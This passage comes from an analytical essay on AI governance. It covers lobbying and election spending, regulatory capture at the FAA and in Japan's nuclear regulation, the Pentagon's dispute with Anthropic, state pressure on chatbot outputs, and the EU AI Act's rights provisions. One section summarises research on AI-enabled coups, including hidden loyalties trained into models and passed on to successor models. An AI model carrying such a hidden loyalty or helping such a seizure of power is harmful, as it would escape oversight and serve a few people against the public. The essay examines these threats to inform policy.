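### Lobbying, elections and jobs since then

Anthropic registered to lobby the US federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026 it declared $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, so the AI companies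 are still catching up with an older technology company. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that such filings don't show whether a company supported each provision it discussed, or whether it got the outcome it wanted.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two rival networks that spent money on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Together the networks spent about twenty times as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia declared spending on lobbying in a record quarter.

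The results were mixed. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, but many were in safe seats, so the figure is weak evidence of its power. Its best-known success came in June, when Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. The defeat could deter other legislators from writing such laws. According to NDTV Profit, it also prompted protests from OpenAI's employees and led Brockman to drop a planned donation of $25 million. Byron Donalds, whom the network had supported with over $2 million in advertisements in Florida, later endorsed state AI regulation.

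In an election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In Stigler's terms, the dispersed majority had begun to pay attention. That attention limits the influence of political spending only somewhat, because a bill must pass every stage of the legislative process and its opponents can stop it at any one of them.

Some of the money is also hard to trace. According to an Intercept analysis cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

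People have also moved between the US government and OpenAI. Dean Ball, the primary author of the government's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a frontier policy team, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. In September, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation recruited Paul Christiano as a director (Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026)). Christiano had headed AI safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing frontier models, and before that had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

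Neither move proves capture. A former official may make a company more careful, and a seat on a nonprofit's board is not a lobbying job. Officials' conduct before they leave is a harder problem, because they may already know where they want to work.

### Do safety rules favour the largest developers?

Some critics of AI regulation think that large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals would find it harder to comply. They borrow an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that American bans on Sunday alcohol sales benefited both Baptists, who supported them for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who made money from them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI, casts sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers.

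There is evidence that regulation can make technology markets more concentrated. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the EU's data protection law, which applied to both small and large companies, took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became more concentrated.

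The frontier AI laws in New York and California place fewer duties on small developers, which suggests they were not designed to keep start-ups out. Both laws reserve some duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and neither applies to a start-up that never trains a model above the computing threshold. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier in a business where one training run costs a billion dollars.

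The exemption helps a company less once it has just outgrown it. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on it, while one with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05%. The argument that regulation favors incumbents is even stronger against licensing, because an applicant with little money may not survive a long wait for approval.

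Many large AI developers have lobbied for weaker safety rules, though they should be lobbying for stricter ones if they expected the rules to protect them. AI companies tried and failed to get Congress to ban state regulation of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. Interviewees in 2024 also described industry attempts to narrow the EU AI Act by raising its computing threshold.

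Anthropic's support for Public First fits self-interest (the bootlegger's motive) and sincere concern equally well, and campaign spending alone can't distinguish the two. A better test is whether a company supports rules that cost it more than they cost its competitors, including rules that exempt smaller competitors.

Some companies may want a moderate rule that they already meet. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may try to turn their existing practices into law, which spares them new costs and forces competitors to match them. Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", which means working with influential states on similar laws that could together amount to a national standard. OpenAI helped shape the laws of California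 and New York. Such laws may still be improvements, but legislators should check how much the laws would change what the companies that helped write them already do.

On the present evidence, then, weak rules are the more likely product of capture in frontier AI, though a licensing system could change that.

### Boeing and Fukushima

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers carry out many certification checks on its behalf, partly because it has too few engineers to do them all. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing later made the software more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but MCAS still relied on a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the full change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots'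 manuals. False sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

In its final report (2020), the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It described cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. It also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who did checks for the FAA perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

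Only part of the Boeing case meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but a company can deceive a regulator without capturing it. FAA managers' decisions to side with Boeing against their own engineers are better evidence of capture.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who do checks on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law reformed certification, but in January 2024 a manufacturing failure caused a panel to blow off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, then admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

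The evidence of capture was stronger in Japan. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission of the Japanese parliament, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012 that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not require it to. In the 1990s, a government safety body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout, and had asked the operators to draft the explanation of why plants did not need to.

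The commission found that the power companies had pressed the regulators to avoid or soften new requirements, because these could lead to shutdowns and help people suing over existing plants. The regulators also wanted to avoid these outcomes. Their main agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so officials who questioned the plants' safety were also questioning their own ministry's policy. The commission concluded that the accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its evidence covers each part of Carpenter and Moss's standard: a clear public interest in preventing a meltdown, a policy that departed from it, and an industry that had pushed for that policy.

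Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The old agency would have found that decision hard to make. But Japan also changed its safety standards when it replaced the agency, and public opinion had turned against nuclear power, so it is unclear how much the staff rule contributed to the refusal.

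### Remedies and their record

A cooling-off period bars officials from working for, or lobbying on behalf of, the companies they regulated for some time after they leave. Research is mixed on whether the prospect of future jobs distorts officials' decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other potential employers. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that lawyers at the US securities regulator who later joined firms defending its targets had, on average, been tougher in enforcement.

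This is probably because the two groups impressed employers in different ways. An examiner could please a company by granting its patent, while a lawyer showed skill by winning. If so, an AI regulator should apply the strictest rules to officials who decide whether a model may be released or how large a fine to impose. Technical testers can impress a future employer by finding flaws, and a long ban would deter many of them from joining the regulator. The rules also need competent enforcement, and one academic told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices often don't know the AI industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

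Better pay makes it easier to recruit people and reduces the temptation to leave, though the best evidence is on recruitment. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a Mexican government programme that randomly assigned recruitment sites to offer salaries of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, with no sign that they were less public-spirited. The experiment did not test whether well-paid officials are better at resisting companies. Governments are unlikely to match what frontier AI companies pay their best researchers, but they may only need to narrow the gap for people who already want to do public work.

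Publishing lists of officials' meetings lets outsiders see who has access. Such lists allowed one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees to report that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Another interviewee expected such disclosure to be only slightly effective, and most of the experts doubted that transparency alone could curb industry influence. A register can show a regulator that it hears too little from public-interest groups, but it doesn't give those groups the staff to attend more meetings. It also misses conversations at dinners and conferences.

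The most direct way for a regulator to depend less on companies' information is to employ its own technical staff. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison covers only two bodies and is not an experiment, and companies choose what to list, but it suggests that public money can buy independent knowledge of frontier models.

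That knowledge protects the public only if decision-makers use it. FAA engineers understood risks that their managers accepted. CAISI has strong technical staff, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations of Anthropic's models seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict them in June 2026. Two months earlier, the White House had removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A rule against industry ties would have given the White House a respectable reason to remove him.

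## How do governments misuse power over AI companies?

The White House removed Burns from a government job, and an administration has wide freedom to choose its own officials. Using state power against a company is more serious, because the company may have done nothing except displease someone in office. Governments have four main ways to use their power against companies.

Governments can investigate selectively, targeting a company for its opinions and then looking for a breach. In an industry with thousands of firms, the company might show that the regulator ignored the same conduct elsewhere, but among five AI developers there may be no similar company to point to. Officials can also make informal threats that leave no record, for example by bringing up a chief executive's interviews while discussing a pending approval. They can withdraw contracts or permissions that a company depends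 on. They can also control what a company's models may say, which affects the models' users as much as the company.

The fullest evidence comes from a dispute over contracts between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon allowed more than the commercial terms, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon saw no security risk in these limits at the time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth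 up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

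On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

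The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post that called Anthropic a "radical left" company. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the Pentagon then told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, had just written a memorandum calling the company hostile when he emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

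The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that did not depend on the language of those posts. An army that builds a system around a supplier's model needs to know that the model will work in a crisis. Michael's memorandum cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that, according to media reports in the court record, this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

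Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument that voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, whereas nobody elects Anthropic's executives. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. The case concerned what else it may do to a supplier it has rejected.

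### Two laws with different wording

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned cases under one of the two laws exclusively to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company weighed less than judicial interference with military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

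| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court and result | California: designation set aside | D.C. Circuit: designation upheld |

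Lin held that the 2010 wording showed Congress was concerned with covert acts such as planting malicious code. A company that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, is not an adversary plotting sabotage.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates its product's design by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The court was willing to assume that the company's intentions were noble. It also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, Bot Mutiny reports.

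Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being named a threat to national security. Under that reading, according to the National Law Review, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could "deny" the government a service, and any developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. Henderson's interpretation seems better, because a definition that covers nearly every software supplier hardly limits the official who applies it.

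### Was it retaliation?

The courts also disagreed about free speech. The wording of the two laws does not explain this disagreement, since the same First Amendment applied in both cases. To prove retaliation in the California court, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by showing that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

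Lin found that it would not have. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was increasingly hostile in the press. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael dated his memorandum 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. In April, officials were discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

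The D.C. Circuit drew a different conclusion about the Pentagon's motive. The Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic through years of the company's campaigning for AI safety, and acted only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. The three judges had already pointed to that refusal in April, in the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

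The courts also disagreed about the technical risk. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could remotely switch off a deployed model, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The D.C. majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones forever. According to MeriTalk, the majority also noted that Claude had already failed to perform some tasks for government users. The California record describes one such failure at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the commercial model. Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

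The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts reviewed different acts. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems and contracts. Lin also reviewed the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Both motives were probably present, so it matters what would have happened to a company that refused quietly. The Pentagon might well have removed its model. But it is hard to see why a quiet refusal would have led the Treasury to drop Claude within days, and the government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban.

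Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

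### A buyer is not a regulator

The Pentagon used its power as a customer. It had no licence to revoke and did not claim that Claude endangered the public. Anthropic estimated that it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026, but it could keep selling to companies with no government work. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A regulator's stop order could cut off every customer at once, and a company cannot opt out of regulation the way it can decline a government contract. In these respects, a government that misused a regulator could do more damage than the Pentagon did.

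But regulators usually have less freedom than buyers, who may reject a supplier because its terms are inconvenient. A regulator needs a reason that its statute recognises. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how often an AI regulator would abuse its powers. It also doesn't show that a country is safer without a regulator, since these officials, like those who used export controls in June, were able to act without one.

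This episode is better evidence about how to write a law. The choice between "subvert" and "manipulate" largely decided whether each designation fell within the statute. A law that let a regulator halt any model posing an "unacceptable risk", without defining the term, would give officials at least as much discretion.

The Pentagon also failed to follow required procedures. Its own rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none. Lin treated these failures as serious. The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the other designation, held that the lack of advance notice had done no lasting harm because Anthropic had objected afterwards and lost. If courts accept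 a later hearing as a sufficient remedy, a regulator has less reason to hold one before it acts.

### Threats and investigations

Officials can also use enforcement powers to apply pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the US Supreme Court decided in May 2024, the official accused of doing so was Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services. That department now contains the office that implements the RAISE Act.

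The NRA, a lobby group for gun owners, sponsored insurance policies that broke New York law, and Vullo was investigating the insurers. According to the NRA, she told executives of Lloyd's of London in early 2018, after a school shooting in Florida, that she would be less interested in their other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider how such ties might harm their reputations. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a group and persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten enforcement to make them do so.

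Vullo had found real breaches of insurance law, so the existence of an offence doesn't show that an official is using enforcement properly. An AI regulator could apply the same kind of pressure through a cloud provider, by hinting that the provider's inspection would go more smoothly if it dropped a certain AI developer as a customer. The developer might never learn why it had lost access to the provider's computers.

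The NRA's victory established a principle but won it no damages. In July 2025, seven years after the events, an appeals court dismissed its claims against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for her to be personally liable.

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, got help sooner. In November 2023 it reported that the social network X was showing ads next to pro-Nazi posts, and several large advertisers left. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the Democratic commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two months later the FTC sent Media Matters a broad demand for documents, saying it was investigating whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain sites. Media Matters said the demand was punishment for its reporting and had made it more cautious about covering the FTC.

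In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand while the case continued, finding that it was probably retaliation. She relied partly on public statements hostile to the group or to similar work, made by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and people he had hired. In October an appeals court declined to suspend her order while the FTC appealed.

An investigation can punish its target even if it never leads to a charge, as the Media Matters case illustrates. The target must pay lawyers, search its files and worry about what it says in the meantime. A frontier AI regulator could impose the same burden through an ordinary information request, and a company's safety reports would give a hostile official more to search through. In the Media Matters and Anthropic cases, Judges Sooknanan and Lin could infer a motive because officials had spoken openly. More careful officials would leave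 judges much less evidence of their motives.

### Control of what models may say

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' opinions of Donald Trump. Somebody had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on their record on antisemitism. Some had put Trump last, while Microsoft's had reportedly declined to rank them. Bailey suggested that such rankings might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, and demanded internal records on how the companies had trained and designed their systems.

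A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a consumer protection case would have been weak. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September, apparently without suing. But even a weak case can work as a threat, because a developer can easily make a model more cautious about a politician and few users would notice. The lack of a lawsuit therefore doesn't show that the letters had no effect.

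China asks for such changes openly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

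A 2024 technical standard explains how companies should test a model and lists 31 risks, including discrimination, privacy breaches and political offences. The company must prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it is tested on. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether, because the model must give acceptable answers to some political questions.

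Officials also run tests of their own. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first test and received no clear explanation. Its staff asked other companies what might be wrong, adjusted the model and passed months later. A company that has to guess what the rules prohibit will probably censor more than they require.

China's Cyberspace Administration has powers that many AI safety advocates want a regulator to have, including testing before release and authority to keep a service off the market. It tests for some risks that any government might want to reduce. But it has no independence, because it is also the office of the Communist Party's commission on internet policy. No court or legislature outside the Party's control can overrule it. If a body with the same powers had to publish its test criteria and defend each refusal before an independent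 judge, political censorship would be harder to present as safety, though whoever wrote the criteria could still build censorship into them.

### If AI can replace the people who refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, allowing a small group to seize power without them.

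They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that are openly loyal to him and obey even illegal orders. An executive could train a hidden loyalty into a company's models, which the government would then install in its systems. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to a model far better than any other at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

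The argument depends on machines that can do most of the work of a coup, and nobody has built them. Drones and data centres also need people to maintain them, and those people can refuse, as soldiers did. Exclusive access to a model would be less useful if a rival company or country had an equally capable one. But a successful seizure of power might be impossible to reverse, and a regulator designed now could still exist when the technology is much stronger.

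A frontier AI regulator would be one of the few bodies able to look for hidden loyalties inside a company's model, so abolishing it would leave the company's leaders unsupervised. Its access would also be useful to a plotter. A head of state who controlled evaluators with the European Commission's rights to a model's weights and to unlogged testing could copy a powerful model, or learn how to get around its safeguards, and leave little trace.

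The argument partly supports both sides of the Anthropic dispute. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would hinder a president who wanted to use AI against the public. But a supplier that can train its own preferences into military systems is also a danger, even if its present leaders mean well. Davidson and colleagues propose that government AI systems follow the law instead of serving any individual, with several suppliers and independent checks. An "all lawful uses" clause is weaker, because the government that wants to use the system is also the first to judge what is lawful. Officers and civil servants can now refuse an order they believe is illegal. If AI systems take over their work, someone must be able to check what those systems will refuse to do, and neither the president nor the supplier should have sole control over that person.

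## Can a regulator protect people's rights against the state itself?

Governments have already harmed people with automated systems, even when no one was planning to seize power. In the Netherlands and Australia, welfare agencies wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people in the name of stopping fraud and saving public funds. A regulator that supervised only AI companies could not have helped them.

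Rights-based governance starts from what each person is entitled to claim, such as privacy, equal treatment or a hearing before a penalty. In risk-based regulation, officials estimate how likely and how serious each harm is, rank the harms, and concentrate on the worst.

Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that would recover €50 million a year in fraudulent claims, but would also wrongly accuse 2,000 families, costing each an average of €5,000. The harm comes to €10 million, so a regulator that only compared totals would approve the software. A rights-based regulator would ask whether those families could see the evidence and answer it before the agency stopped their payments, and whether the software treated people differently because of their origin. The €50 million would not make up for denying the families a hearing.

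A government may still restrict most rights for a good enough reason, but it has to justify the restriction to the people who bear it. A ranking of risks is also useful for deciding which of a thousand systems an inspector should examine first, because rights give little guidance on that.

### How the EU AI Act combines the two

The AI Act sorts systems by risk and adds rights at several points. Article 5 bans some uses, including social scoring and most software that infers employees' emotions at work. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have also covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that people can complain about these systems to the authorities or go straight to court, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A ban resembles a right because a provider can't escape it by showing that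 the benefits exceed the harm. But legislators weighed some benefits against harms when they wrote the bans, for example by letting police use live facial recognition in public places for certain serious purposes.

The next category after banned systems is "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide on jobs, asylum or welfare benefits. Article 27 requires public bodies, companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and where anyone harmed can complain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the duty applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a standard template. Organisations will have to send their results to the national authority that supervises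 the market. However, public bodies carry out their own assessments, and Article 27 doesn't oblige them to abandon a system if the results are bad.

Article 77 gives outside institutions, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to the documents that the Act requires for a high-risk system when they need them for their work. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether somebody's rights were violated, these institutions can ask the market authority to organise a technical test.

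Individuals can use two further articles. A woman who lost her housing benefit after a high-risk system scored her claim could use Article 86 to make the agency explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She could also complain to the market authority under Article 85. The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle her to a ruling on her case or to any money, so she would need a court or another law for those.

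### Testing a regulator's own order

Rights also limit what a regulator may do to protect the public. Suppose a regulator orders an AI developer to keep every user conversation for a year and to let officials search them for people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. (A US judge imposed a similar retention requirement in May 2025, when she ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case.) The developer's consent would not settle the matter, because the privacy at stake belongs to its users. A European court would check that a law authorised the order, then apply the proportionality test.

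The order must serve a legitimate aim. Preventing mass killing clearly qualifies. If officials also wanted to search the conversations for evidence of unpaid taxes, they would have to justify that aim separately.

The order must also be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. It passes this test because a measure only has to contribute to the aim. A careful plotter could run a downloaded model on his own computer and leave the developer no record, but others would be less careful.

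Then the court asks whether the order is necessary or whether a less intrusive one would work as well. A narrower order could have the developer scan conversations automatically, keep only those that look dangerous, and have trained staff pass on the ones that suggest a serious attempt. The regulator could reply that some plots can be detected only from months of innocent-looking questions, which the developer would already have deleted. If the regulator is right, the narrower order is less effective, and the necessity test alone doesn't rule out the broad one.

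The last step compares the burden on rights with the benefit. Imagine 100 million users, of whom 100 are trying to make such a weapon. Software that recognises 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. Under the narrow order, the developer's staff might pass on 300 users to officials, 80 of them plotters. The broad order would give officials all 90, and perhaps a few more from older conversations. Missing even ten plotters is serious when one of them could kill thousands. But the broad order would also give officials access to 100 million people's private questions about their illnesses, marriages and politics.

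The EU's Court of Justice would probably reject the broad order. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's calls and messages, though not their contents. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that giving the authorities general access to the contents of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, which no aim can justify. It later let governments facing a serious threat to national security order companies to keep everybody's records for a limited time. Lawyers could dispute whether these precedents apply to conversations with a chatbot, which are not messages to another person but can reveal at least as much.

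The narrow order has a better chance, particularly if an independent body approves each disclosure and officials may use the material only in weapons cases. Those conditions would also make it harder for a government to look up what its critics had asked.

### Exemptions for security services and public bodies

A court can apply this test only to measures it knows about and has authority to review. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a contractor runs them. A system that police also use against ordinary crime is therefore covered by the Act. But outsiders can rarely check how an agency uses a secret system, or contest what the agency counts as national security.

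Other laws still apply. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants. The applicants sued after Edward Snowden, a contractor for US intelligence, leaked documents about the programme in 2013. They waited eight years for the final judgment, and without the leak they might never have had a case.

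Article 99(8) of the EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far its authorities may fine public bodies. EU data protection law offers the same choice. Germany exempts its public authorities from data protection fines, while the Dutch data protection authority has fined the national tax administration twice. A fine on a public body is an odd punishment, because taxpayers pay it and the treasury receives it. It does put an official finding of fault on record, but an order to stop using a system or delete its data is likely to help people more.

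The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has drafted a treaty with similar gaps. Its Framework Convention on AI requires governments to ensure that they, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, a government can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* shows that Norway chose to apply the rules, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act.

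The convention does not cover national defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. No court enforces the convention. Governments instead report on their compliance to a conference of the parties.

The Council of Europe's convention is also not yet in force. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and a three-month waiting period. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The United Kingdom and the United States had both signed in September 2024 but had not ratified it by then. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

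### Who found the harm in the Netherlands and Australia

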